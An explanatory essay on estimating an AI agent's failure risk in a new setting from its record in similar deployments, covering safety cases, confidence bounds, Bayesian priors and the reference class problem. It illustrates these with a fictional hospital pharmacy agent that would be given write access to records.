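# Arguing from similar deployments: reference classes and safety claims for AI systems in untested settings

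## The question and the ideas needed to state it

An argument from similar deployments estimates how often a system will cause harm in a new setting from how often it, or systems like it, caused harm in past deployments. This is useful to developers of AI systems because customers often want to use the same system somewhere it has never run before. The main alternative is to state a belief about the failure rate in advance and revise it as evidence arrives. Each approach belongs to a school of statistics with its own interpretation of probability. The argument from similar deployments looks more objective because it seems to consist of counting.

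### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement that a system, used in a stated setting, will cause a stated harm no more often than a stated rate. "The agent is safe" does not qualify, because it doesn't specify what record would count against it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a made-up example: a company accepts one version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if, for its own customers, the upper 95% confidence bound on severe failures is below 2.5% of conversations. A safety claim can take the same form, although Zhao is writing about reliability, meaning whether a service works as its users require, and warns that reliability figures support a safety argument only alongside an analysis of hazards.

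A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, cite the definition in a British defence standard, under which the case holds "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". They trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries later adopted it, also after disasters. Regulators set the safety goal, and operators had to show how they would meet it. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that a case can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

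*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the safety case to advanced AI. Under its proposal, a developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The argument always concerns a deployment setting, which consists of the system's users, tasks, permissions, safeguards and surroundings.

### Why some settings stay untested

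A setting is untested when the system has no track record of its own there. If an agent has read a hospital's records for a year and then gets permission to edit them, it enters an untested setting, even though the building, staff and software are the same.

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a task or a request. For a self-driving vehicle, *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) suggests a single trip. A setting's operational profile is the share of each kind of demand in that setting. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) credits the term to Musa's work of 1993. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand. If demands of kind i make up a share pᵢ of the total and the system fails on a fraction qᵢ of them, this probability is the sum p₁q₁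 + p₂q₂ + … over all kinds. Because the sum depends on the shares, a record from one setting does not simply carry over to another, even for the same software.

The same software can have different failure probabilities for different users. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine easier questions for every harder one would see errors about 13% of the time. A user with the reverse mix would see them about 41% of the time.

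Testing an AI system in every setting before deploying it there would take an impractical number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failure on one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to observe even once. If a developer distinguishes ten sectors, five levels of permission and four sets of tools, it has 200 settings to test and would need about two million runs to expect one such failure in each. Many settings are also hard to reproduce in a test. A hospital can try out an agent on dummy records, but the trial is itself a different setting, because people use the agent differently and nothing is at stake.

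AI systems add difficulties that aircraft software mostly did not have. Engineers wrote that software to a specification and froze it after certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of a large AI model discover what it can do after training it. The model's behaviour also shifts with the prompts, documents and tools that a customer adds, and a supplier may update the model without notice. Clymer and colleagues add that users may collectively put more effort into breaking a system's safeguards than its evaluators did, and that some inputs too rare to appear in any test still turn up in use.

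Looking for faults is useful but does not close the gap. Finding an input that triggers a failure shows that failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each appeared, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2.

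### Failures per demand and failed deployments

People who cite a system's record may mean either the fraction of demands that failed within a deployment or the fraction of deployments that failed. If a system fails independently with probability p on each demand, the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of n demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula to calculate the probability of failure over a whole flight from the probability of failure per input.

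If an agent fails once in 100,000 requests and an organisation sends it 5,000 requests a year, the chance of at least one failure in the year is 4.9%. Across forty such organisations, about two deployments would fail. The agent's failure rate is therefore one in 100,000 per request and about two in forty per deployment over a year. In an organisation that sends 500,000 requests a year, the same agent has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once.

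It is harder to use the formula in reverse, to infer the risk in each deployment from the number of failures. Two failed deployments in forty could come from a small risk that all forty shared, or from two organisations with badly configured safeguards and thirty-eight with next to no risk. The count alone is not enough to tell which. This affects how much evidence a developer can claim to have. Forty deployments with 5,000 requests each make 200,000 requests, but the requests within one organisation share its users, permissions and mistakes. Zhao warns that dependent observations can hold much less information than the same number of independent trials. When the question is how settings differ from one another, the sample size is closer to forty.

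### Two readings of probability

A frequentist defines the probability of failure as the share of failures in a long run of demands of the same kind. The true failure rate is then a fixed but unknown number, and a frequentist does not assign a probability to it. Instead, the frequentist calculates an upper confidence bound, using a method that, over repeated use, gives bounds below the true failure rate at most a stated share of the time.

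The simplest case is a clean record. If the true rate were q, the chance of N demands in a row without failure would be (1 − q)^N. The bound is the value of q at which this chance has sunk to some small number α:

(1 − q)^N = α

With 3,000 clean demands and α = 0.05, q is about 0.001. The developer can state a bound of 0.1% per demand at 95% confidence, because if the true failure rate were higher, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by N gives nearly the same answer.) The usual error bar of plus or minus two standard errors is useless here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it shrinks to zero width when a system passes every test, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains.

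The formula is short but it leans on a good deal. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, attaches to it:

- the tests follow the same distribution as the demands in operation;
- the test runs are independent of one another with respect to the cause of failure;
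- the testers have an adequate way to detect any failure;
- there are more than 100 tests, and the system passes them all.

Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor comes close to this ideal. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the right response to a simulated emergency is easy to determine. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in a thousand. In an untested setting, the first assumption is in doubt because the conditions of use have changed.

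Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million tests without a failure as the requirement for claiming, with 99% confidence, at most one failure in a million. For flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy would have to run for more than a million years before its testers could expect one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

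A Bayesian takes a probability to be a degree of belief, and so can attach one to the failure rate itself. The Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a posterior, the distribution after the evidence. A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n cases, the expected rate is then

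(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The result is Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. It works as if the observer had seen one failure and one success before the record began. After 3,000 demands without a failure, it gives a probability of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%, that the next demand will fail.

That figure is the posterior mean, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.1% bound. The comparable Bayesian bound comes from the posterior probability that the rate exceeds some q, which is (1 − q)^(N+1) under the uniform prior. Setting this to 0.05 again gives about 0.1%, but the two bounds have different meanings. A Bayesian can say that, given the prior, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability, whereas a frequentist can say only that the method used to calculate the bound rarely sets it too low. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly mistake the frequentist statement for the Bayesian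 one.

The agreement also depends on the uniform prior, which gives an expected failure rate of one half when there is no evidence. Few people believe that of a system anyone would consider installing. A different prior would change the answer, most of all when the record is short.

### An agent for a hospital pharmacy

In this fictional example, an AI agent has run in 40 organisations, and 2 of them had a serious incident in the first year. Ten of the organisations gave the agent write access, meaning it could change live records as well as read them, and both incidents happened among these ten. Eight organisations were in healthcare, including one that gave write access, and none of the eight had an incident. The developer now wants to deploy the agent, with write access, in a hospital pharmacy.

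| Organisations | Number | Serious incident in first year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, with write access | 1 | 0 |
| Healthcare, without write access | 7 | 0 |
| Other sectors, with write access | 9 | 2 |
| Other sectors, without write access | 23 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 2 |

The record counts failed deployments. Without a count of requests, it gives no failure probability per demand, so the developer can hope to support only a claim about the chance of a serious incident in the pharmacy's first year. Two of the 40 deployments failed, which is 5%. A frequentist who treats the 40 as independent draws from one population can extend the method for clean records to allow for two failures, which gives an upper bound of about 15% at 95% confidence. The rule of succession gives 3 in 42, or about 7%.

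These figures would all be the same if the new customer were a law firm that wanted the agent only to read its files. They all use the 40 organisations as the reference class, which is the set of past cases whose failure frequency the developer applies to the new case. But the pharmacy also belongs to other classes with different failure frequencies, and the class that matches it on both sector and write access contains only one organisation. May the developer argue from the 40, and if so, can it do so without a prior?

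## The argument from similar deployments, premise by premise

Written out in full, the developer's argument about the pharmacy has four premises:

1. In the reference class R, a proportion f of deployments failed.
2. The new deployment belongs to R.
3. Nothing known about the new deployment marks it off from the rest of R in a way that bears on failure.
4. The record of R is complete and accurate.

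So the chance that the new deployment will fail is about f.

If R is the 40 organisations, the pharmacy has about a 5% chance of a serious incident in its first year. The argument needs all four premises, though a sales brochure might give only the count and the conclusion.

### From a class to one of its members

Philosophers call this step direct inference. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is a dog, then the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors reason this way.

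The statistical syllogism is a similar argument, but its conclusion is a plain statement instead of a probability: most As are Bs, this is an A, so this is a B. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock, 2007) allows it whenever the proportion is above one half, and counts it as a stronger reason the higher the proportion is. It is unsuitable for a safety claim. Of the 40 organisations, 95% had no serious incident, so applying the syllogism to each would have given 40 predictions of no serious incident, two of them wrong. A developer should therefore use the version that ends in a probability.

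Neither version is deductive. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, whatever else we learn. Direct inference is defeasible, meaning it gives a good reason for its conclusion until some further fact takes that reason away. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the example of a bird called Tweety. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably believe that she flies. If they learn that she is a penguin, they should believe that she doesn't, and if they then learn that she belongs to a rare flying species of penguin, they should again believe that she does. At each stage, they reasoned correctly from what they knew.

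Pollock distinguishes two ways new information can defeat an inference. A rebutting defeater, such as three serious incidents during a trial in the pharmacy, is evidence against the conclusion. An undercutting defeater, such as the news that the pharmacy wants write access, removes the support for the conclusion without showing that it is false. The chance of an incident may still be 5%, but the 40 organisations are no longer a good reason to think so, because most of them never gave the agent that permission.

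### Developers start where they expect least trouble

The first premise is ambiguous. If R contains only the 40 past deployments, then f is exactly 5%, but the pharmacy isn't one of the 40 and the second premise is false. If R also contains future deployments, the pharmacy can belong to it, but 2/40 is then only the frequency in a sample. Kyburg states explicitly that direct inference starts from general statistics about a whole class, not from a count in a particular sample. The developer therefore has to infer the frequency in the wider class from the 40 deployments before it can apply that frequency to the pharmacy.

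Kyburg also supports this extra step by pointing out that almost all large subsets of a population closely resemble it in composition. A subset of 40 is not very large, but 40 deployments picked at random would probably still be a fair guide to the rest. Developers don't pick customers at random, though. They have good reason to start where the tasks are simple and mistakes do little harm, and customers with a lot to lose have good reason to wait.

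Suppose a developer has 100 potential customers. In 60 of them the agent has a 1% chance of a serious incident in the first year, and in the other 40, where the work is harder, it has a 15% chance. The developer starts with 36 easy customers and 4 hard ones. It should expect about one incident among these 40, a rate of 2.4%. Of the 60 customers still waiting, 36 are hard, so their expected rate is 9.4%, about four times as high, even if the developer has counted every incident correctly and hidden none.

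A selection procedure can distort a sample even when nobody prefers the easy cases. Kyburg describes a room with 100 balls, half of them black. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each, and a tenth urn holds the remaining 55, of which 14 are black. Someone who picks an urn at random and then a ball from that urn will get a black ball about 75% of the time. A developer that signed up one customer from every sector, regardless of how many organisations each sector contained, would distort its sample in a similar way.

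Starting with easy settings is responsible, and a developer that recorded what made them easy can and should work out a separate rate for the hard ones. But that rate may not be very informative. In the example above, the record contains only four hard settings. Although the agent is dangerous in those settings, the chance that all four get through the year without an incident is 0.85⁴, or 52%.

The defender can also point out that the bias may run in the other direction, because early customers get early versions of the software and the developer can fix the faults they find. But then part of the record comes from versions the pharmacy won't use, and the developer still has to estimate how much the fixes helped.

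### Membership is cheap

The pharmacy certainly belongs to the class of organisations that use the agent, but also to the healthcare class and the write-access class. The second premise gives no reason to choose one of these classes over the others.

The second premise also allows contrived classes. Thorn's example is the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Flint is undoubtedly a member, and almost no member reaches twelve, but this is no evidence of how long Flint will live. A developer could similarly group the pharmacy with the 38 organisations that had no incident. At most one of the 39 members can fail, so the failure rate is at most 2.6%. A competitor could instead group the pharmacy with the two organisations that failed and get a rate of at least 67%.

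The natural response is to exclude any class defined by looking at the outcomes. People must be able to check the defining properties before deployment starts, and those properties must let us generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers call properties that meet the second requirement projectible, after Nelson Goodman's work on induction in the 1950s. Pollock builds projectibility into his version of the statistical syllogism, though he admits that no one has a good analysis of it. In practice, contrived classes are not hard to recognise and exclude. But this still leaves classes defined by sector, permissions, size, country, software version and every combination of these, and choosing among them takes further rules.

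### No known difference, or known to have no difference

The third premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the developer doesn't know of any relevant difference between the pharmacy and the other deployments. On the strong reading, the developer knows that there isn't one.

The weak reading makes a safety claim easier to accept when the developer has asked fewer questions, which is a strange result. A developer that never asks how a pharmacy uses its records satisfies the reading easily, but would no longer satisfy it after learning that a wrong dose can get from the record to a patient within the hour.

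But nobody could satisfy the strong reading. Any two deployments differ in countless ways, and even a single deployment changes from day to day. Someone who insisted on proof that none of these differences matters would have to reject all evidence from experience, including the 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B.

The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. If the hospital has to find the relevant difference, the burden falls on the party that knows least about the agent and can't see the other customers' incident reports. The safety-case tradition puts the burden on whoever wants to operate the system, and that seems right here too. The developer should list how the pharmacy differs from the earlier settings, work out how each difference could cause or prevent harm, and look for evidence. If a reasonable search would probably have found any important difference but found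 none, that is some evidence that none exists. A critic who still objects that the pharmacy "might be different" should then have to say how.

In the pharmacy's case the search would be short, because both incidents happened among the ten organisations that gave write access, and an agent that can only read records can't corrupt them. Once write access is considered, the third premise is false for the class of all 40. The defender might say that the pattern was luck. If two incidents fell at random among 40 organisations, the chance that both would be among those ten is 10/40 × 9/39, or 5.8%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. This is a poor defence, because two incidents are too few for a significance test to detect much and there is an obvious mechanism by which write access leads to corrupted records.

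### What the record leaves out

An incident enters the developer's record only if someone notices it, realises that the agent caused it, and reports it. If half of serious incidents are recorded, two reports suggest about four incidents, and the estimated rate among the 40 organisations is 10% instead of 5%.

Under-reporting also weakens the evidence from clean records. Suppose the true rate in healthcare were 20%. With perfect reporting, eight organisations would all have clean records 17% of the time. If half of the incidents went unreported, that figure would rise to 43%. Write access may make under-reporting worse, since data that the agent has wrongly altered can look just like correct data.

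Short observation has a similar effect. All 40 organisations in the example ran the agent for a full year. If 20 of them had run it for only three months, the developer would have 25 years of experience, and two incidents would mean a rate of 8% a year. Even this correction assumes that the risk stays constant over time, but it could well rise if staff check the agent's work less carefully once they are used to it.

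The defender has a better answer here than for the other premises. Serious incidents are harder to miss than minor ones, so the developer can limit its claim to harms that would almost certainly be noticed, such as an injury that triggers an inquiry. It can also pay for an audit of some customers' logs to estimate how many incidents went unreported. But an audit can only find incidents that the logs record, and a reporting rate measured in insurance offices may not hold in hospitals.

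### Whether one deployment has a probability

Even if all four premises were true, some frequentists would reject the conclusion because it assigns a probability to a single deployment. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician von Mises says that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. In his best-known example, men took out life insurance before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium, and a fraction of 0.011 of them died in their forty-first year. Von Mises held that this number is a property of the group, and that "the probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one of its members, Mr X. If we tried to find the correct figure for Mr X by taking more and more of his characteristics into account, we would never finish.

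The philosopher Broad (1937) objected that this argument bears on a different point. If probability is by definition a property of groups, then Mr X has no probability of dying, however many groups he belongs to. Having many groups to choose from is a problem only for someone who thinks he does have one and wants to know what it is. The developer therefore has two separate objections to answer, one about whether the pharmacy has a chance of failure at all and one about which class would reveal it.

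If von Mises is right, the developer can still say how many incidents to expect among its next hundred customers. An insurer covering all hundred could use that figure, but the hospital has to decide whether to install the agent in its one pharmacy.

Other frequentists tried to help people in the hospital's position. In the nineteenth century, John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. He saw that Smith belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that someone has to choose which one to take the frequency from. Hans Reichenbach called the number assigned to a statement about a single case its "weight", and recommended taking it from the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

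Pollock distinguishes general probabilities, which are about a kind of thing, from single-case probabilities, which are about one particular thing. He imagines a make of car with defective door locks in 9% of cars. If a mechanic finds that one car's lock is defective, the probability for that car becomes 1, while the figure for the make stays at 9%. The owner needs the single-case probability to decide whether to trust the lock, and direct inference is a way to get it from the general one.

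One can also give the single-case probability a meaning by treating it as a degree of belief, as Jonathan Fuller proposed for probabilities in medicine. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this proposal misses the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should count in the individual case. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that subjectivists and defenders of most other interpretations of probability face their own versions of the problem.

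### A rule for direct inference, applied to the pharmacy

Thorn reduces Reichenbach's method to two principles. In his notation, freq(T|R) is the frequency of T among the members of R, and PROB(c ∈ T) is the probability that a particular case c belongs to T. For the pharmacy, T is the set of deployments that have a serious incident in their first year.

- **Direct inference:** if you are justified in believing that freq(T|R) = u and that c belongs to R, you have a defeasible reason to believe that PROB(c ∈ T) = u.
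- **Subset defeat:** you lose that reason if you are also justified in believing that c belongs to a narrower class R′, contained in R, and that freq(T|R′) ≠ u.

There is a good argument for preferring the narrower class. If a forecaster had given each of the 40 organisations a 5% chance of an incident at the start of the year, the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes (1 for an incident, 0 for none) would add up to 1.90. Forecasts of 20% for the ten organisations with write access and 0% for the other thirty would have reduced the total to 1.60. Thorn proves a general version of this result in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. If forecasters know the exact frequency in every class, and must give the same forecast for cases they can't tell apart, no forecasts score better than those based on the narrowest class. His proof covers every "proper" scoring rule,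 which is any rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

However, the developer doesn't know the exact frequencies. If it treated the observed frequencies as exact, it would narrow the class from all 40 organisations to the ten with write access, and then to the only healthcare organisation among those ten. That organisation had no incident, so the developer would estimate the pharmacy's risk as zero. One year without an incident in one organisation can't justify that estimate.

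Kyburg's solution is to state each frequency as a range. As Thorn explains it, a narrower class defeats the inference from a wider one if and only if its range does not contain the wider class's range. Suppose we know that 25% of Californians have a degree, but only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do. That range contains 25%, so we can still use 25% for someone from southern California.

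The developer can get the ranges for the pharmacy by calculating 95% confidence intervals, again treating the organisations in each class as independent draws. The table also gives the ranges from calculating only an upper 95% bound.

| Reference class | Incidents | Range with both limits | Range with an upper bound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 2 of 40 | 0.6% to 17% | 0% to 15% |
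| With write access | 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% | 0% to 51% |
| Healthcare | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% | 0% to 31% |
| Healthcare with write access | 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% | 0% to 95% |

With both limits, the last class is too vague to defeat anything, which is a clear improvement. The write-access class still defeats the class of all 40, because its range starts at 2.5%, which excludes the lowest values in the wider class's range. But it then conflicts with the healthcare class, because neither class contains the other and neither range lies inside the other.

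Kyburg has a similar case in which a man is both a Quaker and a Republican, and 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. He thinks neither figure is the right one, and points out that the proportion of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything from 0% to 100%. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* criticises methods that look for a single correct class because they give a range too wide to be useful when two classes conflict like this. Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, acknowledges that these conflicts have been a problem for his system.

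Thorn thinks we can sometimes say a little more. If the frequency is 40% in one class and 60% in the other, and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 40% and 60%. For the pharmacy, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 56%, which covers both classes. Pollock goes further and derives a way to estimate the combined probability. For example, a patient who tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease is surely more likely to have it than a patient with one positive test. But his method needs the rate in each class as an input, and here those rates come from only ten organisations in one class and eight in the other.

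Applying Kyburg's rule to the last column of the table is a misuse of it, though the developer might prefer that column because a safety claim only needs an upper bound. All of those ranges start at zero, and the range for the 40 organisations lies inside all the others, so nothing defeats it and the developer can keep its bound of 15%. But when every range starts at zero, a narrower class can defeat a wider one only by having a lower upper bound, so evidence of a higher failure rate never counts. Even if all ten organisations with write access had had a serious incident, their range would run from 0% to 100% and the developer could go on using the wider class. The rule only works with ranges that can exclude low failure rates as well as high ones, and with those the 40 organisations don't support a figure of 5% for the pharmacy, or a bound of 15%.

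### Analogies and cost forecasts

People often use a simpler argument that sounds similar: X resembles Y, Y is safe, so X is safe. The developer might say that the agent works well at the one healthcare organisation that already gives it write access. Treated as a reference class, this has only one member, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 95%. The analogy itself doesn't include a failure rate, so it can't support a safety claim unless one comes from another source.

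Analogies can still contain information that a count lacks. If that organisation and the pharmacy both require a pharmacist to approve every change before it takes effect, we have a reason to expect similar results, however many organisations there are. The argument from similar deployments also needs reasons like this. To defend its third premise, the developer has to argue by analogy, explaining why the pharmacy resembles the rest of the class in the ways that affect failure.

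Reference class forecasting is a closer relative. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people underestimate the cost and duration of their plans because they focus on each plan's details, the "inside view". Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "outside view", which starts from how similar plans turned out. A planner chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and uses it to adjust the estimate for the new project.

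An early use of the method was for a tram line in Edinburgh, which was forecast in 2004 to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Consultants at Ove Arup and Partners Scotland compared the project with past ones and estimated that a budget of £400 million had an 80% chance of being enough. They said even this was probably too low, because the project was still at an early stage. The line opened three years late, in 2014, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. One project in five should exceed such a budget, so a single overrun doesn't discredit the method, and the consultants' estimate was closer to the final cost than the original forecast was.

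Forecasting a project's cost is easier than estimating the risk in the pharmacy. Planners know which way their own estimates tend to err, so even a roughly suitable class will usually improve them. Every finished project also has a final cost, so 40 past projects provide 40 measurements. The developer's 40 deployments provided only two incidents, and the developer needs an estimate good enough to serve, without other evidence, as a limit on the risk to patients.

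## Which deployments count as similar

The pharmacy belongs to many classes with different failure rates. The developer must decide which rate to apply, and counting the incidents more carefully won't help with that decision. This is the reference class problem, a name Franklin (2010) credits to Reichenbach in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*.

Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, quotes Venn asking why nobody estimates John Smith's chances of survival from people who share his birthplace, his present home and all his other characteristics, since many of these must affect how long he lives. Venn answered that we leave them out for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason". Rare combinations of characteristics leave too few people to average over. Narrowing the class therefore makes it more similar to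 the new case but reduces the evidence it contains.

### Four classes for one pharmacy

The table gives three figures for each class. The upper bounds are the one-sided 95% bounds introduced earlier, and the expected rates come from the rule of succession.

| Reference class | Incidents | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 2 of 40 | 5% | 15% | 7% |
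| With write access | 2 of 10 | 20% | 51% | 25% |
| Healthcare | 0 of 8 | 0% | 31% | 10% |
| Healthcare with write access | 0 of 1 | 0% | 95% | 33% |

The calculations are reproducible and the pharmacy belongs to all four classes, but the observed rate is 0%, 5% or 20%, depending on the row.

The Bayesian expected rate also varies, from 7% to 33%, even though the prior is the same in every row. This fits Hájek's view that Bayesians have a reference class problem of their own. The figure in the last row depends mostly on the prior, because the only evidence is one organisation's clean year, which lowered the expected rate from 50% to 33%.

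Suppose the hospital will accept the agent only if the chance of a serious incident in the first year is below 10%. If the hospital uses expected rates, the developer passes only with the class of all 40. If it uses upper bounds, the developer fails with all four classes and would need a class of at least 29 organisations without an incident.

*Multitudinous outside views* raises the same difficulty for forecasters, who are often told to start from the outside view. Someone has to decide which past events are similar, and if that decision is subjective, the outside view depends on an inside view.

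### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Without the reliability condition, the rule would always select the class containing only the case itself.

An American court once used a reference class to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried. Buchholz (2023) recounts the case in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*. Charles Shonubi was carrying 427.7 grams of heroin when officers arrested him at New York's JFK airport in December 1991. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The first estimate multiplied the amount from the last trip by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. The judgment based on it was overturned because the law required "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers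 whom officers had caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last trips. Choosing that class needs a reason, because Shonubi also belonged to others, such as all smugglers at JFK and, through his day job, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge.

Hájek objects that "reliable" is too vague for the rule to give a definite answer. The pharmacy bears this out. Suppose "reliable" means that the class has some minimum number of organisations:

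| Minimum size | Narrowest class that qualifies | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 40 | All organisations | 5% |
| 9 or 10 | With write access | 20% |
| 2 to 8 | With write access and healthcare, tied | 20% or 0% |
| 1 | Healthcare with write access | 0% |

As the minimum falls, the answer rises from 5% to 20%, then splits into two different answers, then drops to zero. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify what the minimum should be.

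Buchholz partly disagrees with Hájek. He thinks a large sample is an important part of reliability, though perhaps not all of it, and that the vagueness does little harm once the purpose is clear. When the purpose is prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. People can apply that standard when they can check many predictions against outcomes, but the developer has only one prediction to make about the pharmacy, and nobody can check it until the year is over. The developer could instead tie reliability to the safety claim by requiring a class large enough that a clean record would support the claim. For the hospital's 10% limit, that means at least 29 organisations, so only the class of all 40 qualifies, but three quarters of those organisations never let the agent change a record.

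The tie in the table illustrates another of Hájek's objections, that we can't rank all classes by narrowness. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other. We can't rank them by counting properties either, since adding one property each to "men" doesn't make them equally narrow. The write-access and healthcare classes can't be ranked for the same reasons, even though one has ten members and the other eight.

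Dropping a narrow class completely because its statistics are poor also wastes information. Wallmann makes this point with an example from Stone. The Ace Urn Company orders red and black balls for its urns, and 51% of them are red. Its Taiwan division orders somewhere between 1% and 52% red. You draw a ball from an urn marked "Made in Taiwan" and have to guess its colour. Under Kyburg and Teng's rules, the wide range for Taiwan does not conflict with the precise figure for the company, so you should use the precise figure and guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, because almost all of the Taiwan range lies below one half. In the pharmacy's case, two incidents among only ten organisations with write access are still a warning.

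### Splitting a class only where it makes a difference

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different limit on narrowing. He would start with the broadest class and split it only by properties known to be statistically relevant, using all of them. A property C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B|A, C) ≠ P(B|A), meaning that learning a member has C changes the probability of B. A class is homogeneous when no relevant split remains. Salmon would use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case, because splitting it by an irrelevant property would discard evidence without changing the probability.

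Write access seems relevant to the pharmacy's risk, but the incident rates give little evidence that sector matters. The rate is 5% overall, 20% with write access and 0% in healthcare. However, seven of the eight healthcare organisations gave the agent read-only access, and no organisation with read-only access had an incident in any sector. If sector made no difference and write access carried a 20% risk everywhere, the eight healthcare organisations would have had an 80% chance of a year without incidents, because only one of them was at risk. Their clean record is therefore what we would expect if healthcare were irrelevant. Write access still seems to matter outside healthcare, where two of the nine organisations with write access had an incident and none of the 23 with read-only access did.

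This is the best reason so far to prefer one row of the table. Under Salmon's rule, the developer should use the write-access class and its rate of 20%, unless it has evidence that the rate differs by sector among organisations that give write access. Its only evidence on this is a comparison of one healthcare organisation with nine others.

Salmon's definition concerns probabilities, however, and the developer has only counts. Suppose it split the 40 organisations into two equal halves by an irrelevant property, such as the first letter of their names. Both incidents would fall in the same half 49% of the time, giving rates of 10% and 0%. About half of all irrelevant splits would therefore look relevant. To exclude them, the developer needs either much more data or some prior idea of which properties could matter.

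Franklin defines relevance as correlation. The colour of a traffic light is relevant because green goes with safety, but the colour of the car ahead is not. He allows us to measure a correlation in the data or to rely on what we already know, as when we assume that Shonubi's job at the toll booth had no bearing on how much heroin he carried. The ideal class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. If it is too small or empty, Franklin falls back on wider classes that share some of those features, and if those classes conflict, he says the problem is unsolved.

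### Two attempts to go further with specific classes

Thorn's proof that the most specific class gives the most accurate forecasts requires known frequencies. When the frequency in a narrow class is uncertain, he uses an expected frequency instead, calculated by treating the narrow class as a typical subset of the wider one. In one of his examples, which Wallmann repeats, a company of 100 soldiers includes 25 non-commissioned officers, and either two or three of them are in its ten-person command unit. Of all the possible groups of ten with two or three non-commissioned officers, about 53% have two, so the expected frequency in the command unit is 24.7%.

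Wallmann accepts the general approach but argues that these weights don't match how frequencies vary in the world. They might not, because a command unit isn't a random sample of soldiers, and organisations don't grant write access at random. If the ten organisations with write access were typical of the 40, we would expect half an incident among them, but there were two.

Wallmann also notes that Thorn's result is about accuracy over every member of the class, whereas someone may want the best decision in a single case. Pollock's answer is that "all cases are single cases", and someone who reasons well in each will tend to get them right. That is more convincing for a developer with a hundred customers than for a hospital with one pharmacy. Jon Williamson instead guards against the worst outcome by taking the value closest to one half within the range the evidence allows. With the two-sided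 ranges from the previous section, that gives 17% for the class of all 40 and 50% for the write-access class. This method is cautious, but the developer would still have to choose the class.

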